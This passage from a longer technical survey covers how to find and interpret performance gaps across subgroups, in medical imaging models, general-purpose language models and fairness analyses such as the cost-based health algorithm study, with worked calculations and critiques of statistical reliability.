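Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates among images that CLIP places inside and outside the subgroup, and p and q are the shares of those two sets that CLIP placed correctly. Suppose a model is wrong on 26% of the photos that CLIP labels "dark" and 12% of the others, with p = 80% and q = 90%. The corrected error rate for dark photos is (0.26 × 0.9 − 0.12 × 0.2) ÷ 0.7, or 30%.

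The formula assumes that CLIP's errors are unrelated to those of the model under test. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. For example, a blurred pedestrian may cause errors in both models.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted attributes such as age band, camera and image quality from medical images themselves, and adjusted the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with known attributes. They used the resulting groups in five existing training methods on three datasets. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, but balanced accuracy fell in four.

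### Fifteen subgroups of chest X-rays

Most tests of subgroup discovery use planted failures. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a simplified version of Domino to 223,228 real chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They trained a model on 80% of the images to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They formed 15 clusters from another 10%, then assigned each image in the last 10% (22,281 images) to a cluster and measured the model's performance on those images.

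Their version uses only CLIP's embedding and the model's prediction, whereas the original Domino also uses the true diagnosis. A hospital could therefore also assign new patients to a cluster before anyone has checked their diagnosis. For comparison, the researchers broke the results down by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray.

| | 15 discovered subgroups | 17 recorded subgroups |
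|---|---|---|
| Number of test images | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Accuracy significantly different from the other images | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |

The comparison favours the discovered subgroups. Frontal X-rays make up 18,894 of the 22,281 test images, so the model's accuracy on them can hardly differ from the average. Bissoto and colleagues also used only single attributes. Combinations, such as older patients with support devices, might have shown larger gaps.

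To find out what the clusters contained, the researchers checked which recorded attributes were much more or less common inside each cluster than outside. These are eight of the 15:

| Subgroup | What sets it apart | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers, X-rays taken from behind, Pacific Islanders | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
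| A9 | Women, positive predictions, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A13 | Side views | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| A0 | Men, high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A4 | Support devices, partly unexplained | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| A14 | Support devices, partly unexplained | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| A6 | Unexplained | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The clusters depended most on how the X-ray was taken. Side views rarely shared a cluster with frontal views, and X-rays taken from the front tended to fall into different clusters from those taken from behind. Patient characteristics mattered less, although fluid in the lungs was associated with seven clusters. Pacemakers were recorded for only 200 of the test images but still stood out in A10.

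Other differences remained unexplained. A6 had no strong association with any recorded attribute. A4 and A14 had similar profiles, but the model found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The two groups may differ in something that nobody recorded, such as the patient's position.

The explanations also depend on the embedding. When the researchers replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version for biomedical images, the gaps stayed about the same size, but the descriptions changed. Four clusters were associated with lung diseases, where none had been before, and the link to body mass index disappeared. A cluster with pacemakers and low accuracy appeared with both embeddings, which makes that finding more credible.

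Bissoto and colleagues then retrained the model to do better on A10. Balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but a gain of that size on 200 images could easily be due to chance.

### Gaps that the method partly creates

A5 looks like the study's most alarming result because its accuracy was 0.61, against 0.87 overall, but most of the imbalance between its sensitivity and specificity comes from the way the algorithm formed the cluster. The algorithm groups images partly by the model's predictions, and nearly every image in A5 had a positive prediction. Any set of images with only positive predictions has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, even if someone picks the images at random.

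A5's low accuracy is also unsurprising. When every prediction in a group is positive, the group's accuracy equals its precision. The study's overall figures imply that about 58% of the model's positive predictions were right, so A5's 61% is typical. A developer could have learned the same thing from the model's overall precision, without clustering.

The AUC of 0.67 is harder to dismiss because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. But A5 contains mainly images with high scores, and cases are harder to rank correctly without the easy, low-scoring ones. This was the only statistically significant AUC gap in the study. Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in sensitivity and AUC show that prevalence alone cannot explain the gaps. That is true, but sorting by prediction could also contribute, since it can lower sensitivity in clusters dominated by negative predictions.

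This effect remains even though the researchers used separate images to form and to measure the clusters, because they also assigned the test images to clusters partly by prediction.

Comparing clusters with random ones can help. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped chest X-rays by their balance of fine and coarse detail, without using predictions or diagnoses. It then compared these clusters with random ones of the same size and with the same share of diseased patients. The AUC varied more between the real clusters than between the random ones, in some cases almost twice as much. A fair control for A5 would also need to have similar model scores. If its AUC were about 0.67 too, grouping the A5 images together would add no new information.

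### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Somebody has to describe a cluster in words, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow", before a company can collect the right data or delay a launch in snowy regions. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning and showed them sets of 20 photos in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students did not know which was which. For each set, they described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on.

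The researchers then looked for up to 40 photos that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
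| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its clusters were wrong. Some of the verdicts may also be wrong, because an accuracy measured on 40 photos has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points.

Clusters that looked coherent were no more reliable than others. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out only the errors from a larger group. For example, a cluster may show 20 giraffes behind fences that the model missed but leave out 200 similar giraffes that the model found.

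The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each cluster. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the clusters, including one they described as "broccoli on pizza", and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Doctors looking at X-rays might do better than students looking at holiday photos, or they might do worse because the differences between X-rays are often subtle.

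In the chest X-ray study, the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in cluster A0, where men with a high body mass index are unusually common. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors could check such patients themselves instead of relying on the model. But A0 does not include all men with a high body mass index. Across the whole study, sensitivity was 48% for men and 47% for morbidly obese patients, about the same as the overall 47%. Before a hospital changes its procedures, someone should measure the model's sensitivity for men with a high body mass index directly.

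### Confirming a subgroup on new cases

To test a description, the tester first writes it as a rule that other people can apply without seeing the model's predictions. If they can see the errors, they may sort doubtful cases to fit the description. They then apply the rule to cases that were not used in the search, and the tester compares the model's performance inside and outside the subgroup. A tester who tests several descriptions also has to correct for multiple comparisons.

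Suppose a cluster of missed fractures suggests that the fracture model does badly when the patient is wearing a cast. To detect a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 65%, the tester needs about 75 new fractures with a cast and 75 without. Searching the hospital's records for casts takes much less work than labelling every X-ray.

A language model can sort large collections into subgroups. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) built SemSlicer, which labels a dataset by any criterion the user writes in plain words. They report that it produces accurate subgroups at low cost. A person should still check a sample of the labels, because labelling mistakes can shrink or create a performance gap between subgroups.

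A tester can also check a cluster that nobody has managed to describe, such as A6. The algorithm assigns new images to it by the same rule, and the tester checks whether the model still performs poorly on them. Bissoto and colleagues recommend sending patients in such a cluster to a specialist and keeping its images as a difficult test for later versions of the model. A hospital can do this only if it runs the clustering software alongside the model, because a doctor cannot tell from a model card which patients belong to A6.

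## Breaking down the results of general-purpose language models

The fracture model has one task, and a hospital can test it on a sample of its own patients. A general-purpose language model writes code, explains contracts and translates recipes for anyone who asks, so there is no single population to sample and no obvious list of factors. Bi and colleagues note that developers pool data from many fields, languages and users and often train for average performance. A model can therefore have a good overall score but perform badly for rare users, specialised tasks or less represented languages.

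### What a subgroup can be

Testers seldom know who wrote a prompt, so they mostly sort test cases by properties of the text or the task.

| Property | Example of a comparison |
|---|---|
| Language or dialect of the prompt | The same question in English and in Yoruba |
| Person described | A question about an older job applicant and the same question about a younger one |
| Skill required | Calculating with large numbers and finding a name in a passage |
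| Topic | Contract law and anatomy |
| Length of the task | An answer that takes one lookup in a table and an answer that takes three |

Results by language come closest to a breakdown by user, because the speakers of a language are a real group of people. Results grouped by the kind of person described in the text show how a model treats the people it writes about, who may not be the people using it. The toxicity scorer's template sentences had the same limitation.

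Skills, unlike age bands, also overlap. A question about a drug dose may require reading a table, dividing two numbers and knowing some chemistry. If the model gets it wrong, the error counts against all three skills, even if its only mistake was in the division. When subgroups overlap, overall accuracy is no longer a weighted average of the subgroup accuracies.

### Skill labels assigned by a model

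Few benchmarks record which skills each question requires. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, had a language model add this information to 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of them combining text with images:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes a step-by-step solution to each question.
2. After each step, it names the skill it used, from general to specific. For a question about sheet music, the list runs from "perception" to "treble clef recognition".
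3. The researchers group questions that share a skill, even if they come from different benchmarks. They merge near-identical skill names and keep groups of at least 100 questions.

This gave them 332 groups on which to score any model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading models of the time, were within 0.4 points of each other overall. But Gemini was 18 points better than the average of the other two at computing molar mass and 19 points worse at applying constitutional law.

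The largest of several hundred gaps is likely to be large by chance alone. If three models each had a true accuracy of 60% and answered independently, the largest of 332 such gaps on groups of 100 questions would be about 17 points. Real models tend to miss the same questions, which makes chance gaps smaller, but the two headline figures alone are still weak evidence.

A second experiment gives better evidence that at least some of the skill differences were real. For each question, the researchers used all the other questions to work out which of the three models was best at the relevant skills, then gave the question to that model. Accuracy was up to 3.2 points higher than when one model answered every question.

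Moayeri and colleagues also checked the labels by mixing each question's listed skills with an equal number of unrelated ones and asking three other models which were relevant. The models judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels relevant, and people who checked a smaller sample accepted 95.7%. The labels were about as good on questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. In the paper's example, GPT-4o misread the notes on the page but named the right skills. The check does not show whether GPT-4o left out relevant skills.

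### Capability trees

With a flat list of skills, someone has to choose a level of detail. "Algebra" may be too broad to act on, while a very specific skill may have only a handful of questions. A capability tree covers all levels at once, from the whole benchmark down to single questions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, build one from a list of questions and a record of which ones the model got right:

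1. A language model describes the skill that each question tests.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar lists.
3. The k-means algorithm sorts the questions into clusters, using the number of clusters that separates them most clearly. It then splits each cluster in the same way until only single questions remain.
4. Working upwards from the single questions, a language model writes a description for every cluster that covers the smaller clusters inside it.

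The program then searches the tree from the top for clusters where accuracy is significantly below a threshold set by the user. It reports a cluster only if all its reasonably large subclusters are also below the threshold. If a model is bad at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic, the program skips "algebra" and looks further down, where it may find that the model is weak specifically in abstract algebra.

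On MATH, a set of competition problems, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of those about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Zeng and colleagues then generated training problems aimed at the weak spots of another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Training on these problems raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics problems. But the program runs a test at every cluster it visits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some reported weaknesses will be false alarms unless the user sets a stricter threshold.

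The level of detail matters for languages too. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes a model that was weak on the cultural side of translation overall. Within that category, it was weak on references to ethnic groups and their cultures but not on French topics. The paper's method found all 43 weak categories that an earlier tool had found, plus 73 more, though some of the additional categories could be false alarms.

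EvalTree groups questions by what they test and looks at the model's results only afterwards. Its clusters may therefore cut across the real weak spots, as happened when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered limb X-rays. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, use the results to build the tree. At each branch, a language model reads the questions and reference answers and proposes ten ways to divide them into two to five groups. It doesn't see how the tested models answered. The program sorts the questions according to each proposal and keeps the one with the highest score:

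score = (½ × fall in variance within models + ½ × rise in variance between models) × balance

The first variance measures how much one model's results vary from question to question, averaged over the models. For right-or-wrong answers, each model's variance is p(1 − p), where p is its accuracy. The second variance measures how far apart the models' accuracies are. Balance is 1 when the groups are of equal size and falls towards 0 as the smallest group shrinks.

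Suppose two models each have 80% accuracy, and a proposal divides the questions in half. If both models get 95% in one half and 65% in the other, the variance within models falls by 0.0225, and the score is about 0.011. If the second model instead gets 65% in the first half and 95% in the other, the variance between models also rises by 0.0225, and the score doubles. The method therefore gives higher scores to groups on which the models differ than to groups that are harder for all of them.

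Chen and colleagues built trees from 1,500 questions per benchmark and kept another 1,500 to check the results. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| Anatomical structures | 61.9% | 81.0% |
| Market reasoning in microeconomics | 83.3% | 100% |
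| Contract law | 88.9% | 77.8% |

A new version of a model can also get much worse at one skill while its overall score barely changes. GPT-5.4 scored within 0.7 points of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, on the reading test DROP, but 41.2 points lower at computing with large numbers.

These gaps may be less reliable than they look. The anatomy figures are consistent with 13 and 17 right answers out of 21, and 41.2 points is consistent with 7 questions out of 17. A difference of four questions in 21 could easily be due to chance. Gaps this large would be much stronger evidence in groups of at least 100 questions, the minimum the researchers used when they built the trees.

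The check on new questions is more informative. TIDE's ranking of a model's weak groups stayed similar on MMLU-Pro, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.10 to 0.80 for EvalTree. But accuracy in TIDE's weak groups on this benchmark was only 1.4 to 12.3 points below the model's average. When the researchers picked splits at random from the same proposals, the ranking was just as stable, but the weak groups were only 1.5 points below average instead of 13.6. Using the models' results to choose splits therefore helped to find bigger weaknesses, but not more stable ones. All of these results come from single English questions with automatic scoring, and Chen and colleagues have not tested the method on conversations or on longer tasks that a model carries out alone.

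### Long tasks and small tests

The length of a task can matter more than its topic. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 160 questions that each asked for a renewal code in a set of linked tables. The model answered 102 correctly. Some questions took one lookup, from a project to its code, while others took three, from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary and then to the code. The model's error rate was 7.5% on the one-lookup questions and 65% on the three-lookup questions. In several cases, it stopped partway and returned the vendor or the subsidiary.

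The researchers had built this difficulty into the test to see whether their method would confirm it. They fixed a list of ten yes-or-no properties in advance and compared error rates with and without each property on half the questions. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, they randomly reassigned the yes-or-no labels to create 200 fake properties, or decoys. For any threshold, the decoys give an estimate:

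estimated share of false findings = (real properties ÷ decoys) × decoys above the threshold ÷ real properties above the threshold

If 6 of the 10 real properties and 8 of the 200 decoys are above the threshold, the estimate is (10 ÷ 200) × 8 ÷ 6, or about 7%. The researchers accepted estimates of up to 10%. A property also had to show a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on the other half of the questions.

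Six properties passed, and five of them described the same problem with long chains. The older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected the same six and produced fewer false positives in simulations, so testers don't need decoys to select these properties.

SliceLine found groups of questions with high error rates in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, but the method confirmed none of them. The model may still have done worse on some kinds of question than on others. In simulations with samples of this size, the method confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It needed a gap of at least 36 points to succeed in 80% of cases.

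### Active subgroup discovery

A person can sometimes recognise a pattern that isn't on any list of properties. When researchers asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, it answered Montreal, and it also said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, but they would make sense if the model treated colder cities as more northern. But nobody can read thousands of answers to find other examples.

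Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, try to get the most out of a limited number of human judgements. They start with a set of texts, a few of which someone has marked as inside or outside the subgroup:

1. Train a small classifier on the marked texts, using the numbers that a language model calculates internally for each text.
2. Pick the text whose membership the classifier is least sure about, and ask a person whether it belongs.
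3. Add the answer to the marked texts, retrain the classifier and repeat until the budget for human answers runs out.

The finished classifier sorts all the remaining texts, so a tester can measure the model's error rate inside and outside the subgroup. Zhang and colleagues tried this on online comments from a toxicity dataset. For comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree", their best classifier was right 85.8% of the time after 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. Classifiers for comments about women or Christians needed only a few hundred labels, probably because those comments contain telltale words. For some subgroups defined by readers' reactions, the classifiers barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

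This experiment tested whether the method could learn subgroups that other people had already defined, so it does not show that the method can discover an unknown failure. The 85.8% is the best result from many combinations of settings. A classifier that always answered "no" would also have high accuracy if the subgroup were small.

### When a model does the labelling or grading

All these methods rely on a language model to describe, sort or represent the test cases, and the model can make mistakes. Jung and colleagues used two OpenAI models to organise votes from LMArena by topic. The models described each prompt and arranged 400 clusters of prompts into broader categories. People then had to move 13% of the clusters to a different category and add some categories. Such mistakes can shrink or widen a measured gap, just as wrong labels for race or gender can.

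Grading errors can do more damage. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but an essay or a piece of advice requires judgement, and testers often use another language model to grade it. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists four known problems with such graders: they tend to favour the answer shown first, longer answers, and answers from models in their own family, and they become less reliable in languages with little training data.

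The last problem affects a breakdown by language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that graders were consistently better at comparing two answers in European languages than in African ones, especially on cultural subjects. The paper also examines how graders can favour the answer in the more widely used language when the two answers are in different languages.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in both English and Yoruba. The grader judges 95% of the English answers correctly but only 75% of the Yoruba ones, and is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers. The measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% in English and 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% in Yoruba. The whole 16-point gap comes from grading errors. A grader that accepted almost any answer in Yoruba could also hide a real gap in accuracy.

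A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For Yoruba, that is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25), or 90%. To estimate those rates, people must check a sample of answers in each language. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore covers whether researchers validated the grader in every language they used it for and gave confidence estimates for each one. *BabelJudge* offers a cheaper check that needs no human labels. It damages a copy of a good answer in a known way and tests whether the grader prefers the original, showing the two answers in both orders.

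Human graders can be uneven as well. When Zeng and colleagues built a capability tree from votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a cluster about ethical and inclusive communication. The cluster contained many requests for toxic content. GPT-4's apparent weakness came from the voters, who tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

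### What developers and outsiders report

Developers of language models usually publish their test results in a model card, system card or technical report. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 186 such release reports and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including disparate performance, meaning systematically unequal results across groups such as speakers of different languages. A score of 0 meant no evaluation of the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the test.

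On disparate performance, 121 of the 186 release reports scored 0. Coverage of sensitive content, such as hate speech, was better, but half the reports still had nothing on it. The averages for disparate performance varied widely between developers:

| Developer | Developer's own release reports | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2.0 (6 reports) | 3.0 (8 evaluations) |
| Alibaba | 1.4 (10) | 3.0 (7) |
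| Google | 1.3 (15) | 3.0 (42) |
| Anthropic | 0.7 (9) | 2.9 (36) |
| DeepSeek | 0.6 (5) | 3.0 (9) |

OpenAI's 17 reports averaged 1.2 and Meta's eight averaged 0.75, while xAI's three all scored 0. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not how well the model did or how good the test was. The researchers finished collecting reports in October 2025, so the figures do not cover newer models.

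Across all seven subjects, outside evaluations averaged 2.64 and developers' reports 0.77, but the comparison favors outside evaluations because the researchers searched for them subject by subject. A developer's report that ignored unequal performance got a 0, while an outside study of toxicity that ignored it did not. Judging from the quarterly averages, the 65 release reports that covered unequal performance at all scored about 2.0. Developers' main failing was therefore leaving the subject out, though those who covered it usually gave results without explaining much of the method.

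Ten interviews with people involved in developing models suggest why. One interviewee said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it can embarrass them, while bias and unequal performance pose less risk to their reputation. Others mentioned a lack of staff and of meaningful tests. Developers of general-purpose models also often don't know where people will use them. Reuel and colleagues accept this as a reason for skipping tests of specific applications, which they left out of their study, but they think developers can often assess unequal performance without knowing the application.

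They also warn that more reporting would not be enough by itself. Developers could respond with superficial tests, and a single figure for each group can still hide problems affecting people who belong to more than one of them. Outsiders cannot fill every gap either, because they mostly test popular models from the United States and China. Speakers of a less common language may rely on a model that hardly anyone outside the company that made it has examined.

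## What a performance gap between subgroups does and does not show

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that readers can't safely infer unfairness from a performance gap between subgroups, or fairness from equal results, though they tend to do both. Even the best possible model, trained and tested on unlimited representative data, usually performs unequally when the groups' data differ. If the data are biased, equal results can hide a serious problem.

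### An accurate model with unequal results

Suppose a model screens people for a disease and knows only whether each person has a certain warning sign. In both groups, the risk of disease is 10% without the sign and 60% with it. But 50% of group B have the sign, compared with 20% of group A. The model flags everyone who has it. These are the results for 1,000 people from each group, with a last column that adjusts group B to group A's mix:

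| | Group A | Group B | Group B, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and ill | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but healthy | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged but ill | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged and healthy | 720 | 450 | 720 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 75% | 84% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 86% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 60% |

No other rule that uses only the sign would be more accurate in either group. The model correctly classifies 90% of people without the sign and 60% of those with it, and its accuracy is lower in group B because more people there have the sign. It is also unclear which group is worse off. Group B has lower accuracy and three times the rate of false alarms, but the model misses 40% of the ill people in group A and only 14% in group B.

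In the last column, each person in group B who has the sign counts as 0.4 of a person (20% ÷ 50%), and each person without it counts as 1.6 (80% ÷ 50%). Group B then has the same share of people with the sign as group A, and every gap disappears, so the gaps came entirely from the difference in how common the sign is.

### How the groups came to differ

Reweighting doesn't always remove a gap. Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when it should, and the answer depends on why the groups' data differ.

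In the example, the inputs are distributed differently in each group, but people with the same inputs have the same risk, whichever group they belong to. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Matching the groups on their inputs removes the gap, and adding group membership as an input would not improve the model's predictions.

The same input can also carry a different risk in each group, because something the model can't observe affects the risk and is more common in one group. Suppose 20% of both groups have the sign, but the risk with the sign is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The model is 84% accurate in group A and 80% in group B. Reweighting doesn't change this gap, since the same share of each group already has the sign.

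A model given each person's group could also raise its accuracy in group B to 84% by flagging nobody there, because most people in group B with the sign are healthy. Accuracy would then be equal in both groups, but the model would miss every ill person in group B, whereas the original model found half of them.

In medical imaging, the condition usually causes what appears in the image, as when a fracture shows up on an X-ray. If fractures look the same in two groups but are more common in one, a model without group membership as an input has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Only measures that depend on prevalence, such as precision, will differ. If developers add group membership as an input, the model will require stronger evidence to predict a fracture in the group where fractures are rarer, so sensitivity will differ too.

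A disease may also look different in each group, or several of these differences may occur together. In such cases, matching on the inputs alone or on the diagnosis alone does not generally remove the gap. Pfohl and colleagues analysed six cases, and in none of them does the best possible model guarantee equal results.

### Weighted tests

Their practical proposal is to compare each subgroup with the whole test set, reweighted to resemble that subgroup:

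difference = average result in the subgroup − weighted average result over all cases

Each case's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same value of a chosen control variable belongs to the subgroup. In the screening example, 200 of the 700 people with the sign are in group A, so each gets a weight of 0.29. People without the sign each get a weight of 800 ÷ 1,300, or 0.62. Accuracy in the weighted test set is 84%, the same as in group A. These weights cannot exceed 1. Methods that divide by the probability instead can give a few unusual cases very large weights, which makes the result unstable.

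The meaning of the test depends on the control variable:

| Control variable | What a difference near zero suggests |
|---|---|
| The model's inputs | The same inputs lead to the same outcomes in every group, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| The true outcome | The groups differ in prevalence, but the disease looks the same in each |
| The model's score | The same score means the same risk in every group |

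A difference near zero does not mean the model is good. If the screening model made the opposite mistake and flagged only people without the sign, its accuracy would be 16% in group A and 25% in group B, and reweighting would remove that gap too. More realistically, a face detector might fail in dim light because its developers trained it on too few dark photos. If one group takes more photos in dim light, matching on lighting will remove the gap, even though better training could have prevented it.

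The test on inputs also becomes uninformative when the inputs reveal the group. If almost nobody in group A has inputs like those of group B, a good model can learn a separate rule for each group without being given group labels. The difference will then be close to zero even if the same disease develops quite differently in the two groups.

*Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, also warns that choosing the right control variable takes knowledge of the field and that a bad choice can give misleading results. Suppose a hospital uses its oldest X-ray machines in its poorest district. Comparing only patients scanned on the same make of machine could remove a gap between rich and poor patients, even though the machines are part of the problem.

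Testers can sometimes avoid weights by controlling for a difference when they collect the data. Barocas and colleagues describe a study in which Black and white speakers read the same words to commercial speech recognition systems. The systems made more errors for Black speakers. Since the words were identical, the researchers could be fairly sure that the problem was in how the systems processed sound rather than how they predicted vocabulary.

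### Simulations and census records

Pfohl and colleagues first checked their predictions on simulated data, with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases in each setting. The results mostly matched the theory. Adding group membership as an input improved the model's predicted probabilities wherever expected. But sensitivity and specificity did not both improve, and often one rose while the other fell.

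They then used California records from US census surveys. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these data. One model used inputs such as age, education, occupation and working hours to predict whether each of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who earned that much ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. A second model predicted which of about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance.

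For income, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved the predictions only slightly, and matching on the other inputs explained much of the gaps between groups. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved them for nearly every group, and matching generally did not explain the gaps. The insurance result would give a developer reason to look for missing inputs, or to ask whether the same circumstances lead to different insurance for different groups.

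The income model also had a problem that better modelling could fix. Its predicted probabilities were wrong for a small combined group of Native American, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Training a separate model for each group corrected the probabilities, but adding race and ethnicity as an input did not. The researchers suspect the errors arose because the group made up too little of the training data.

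### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

All these tests rely on the recorded outcome being the one that matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm for which this was not true. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

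The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost an average of $35,541 and $34,059. A model card that broke down the accuracy of cost predictions by race would have shown almost no gap.

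Obermeyer and colleagues had health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could also compare how ill patients with the same score were. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score. The health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to the relationship between Black patients and the health system, including discrimination and low trust. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

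The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. All three were reasonably good at finding patients with high costs and patients with many conditions, but they selected different people:

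| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a combination of health and cost, but kept the same inputs and training method, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

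### When the test labels are biased

The researchers could find the problem because they had a second outcome to compare with cost. Testers often have only one set of labels, and if those are wrong more often in one group, a breakdown can make the model appear to perform better for the group where it actually performs worse.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in each group are ill, but doctors recorded 50 of the 200 in group B as healthy. A model that classified every patient correctly would appear to raise 50 false alarms in group B, so its accuracy measured against the records would be 95% there and 100% in group A. A model that learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes would score 100% in both groups while missing a quarter of the ill patients in group B.

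*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) makes this argument against a well-known study of chest X-rays, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three public collections with more than 700,000 images in total, and measured how often the models gave the label "no finding" to patients who had a disease. In the collection with the most detailed records, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Groups with a high rate of this error tended to have a low rate of the opposite error, so random mistakes could not explain the pattern.

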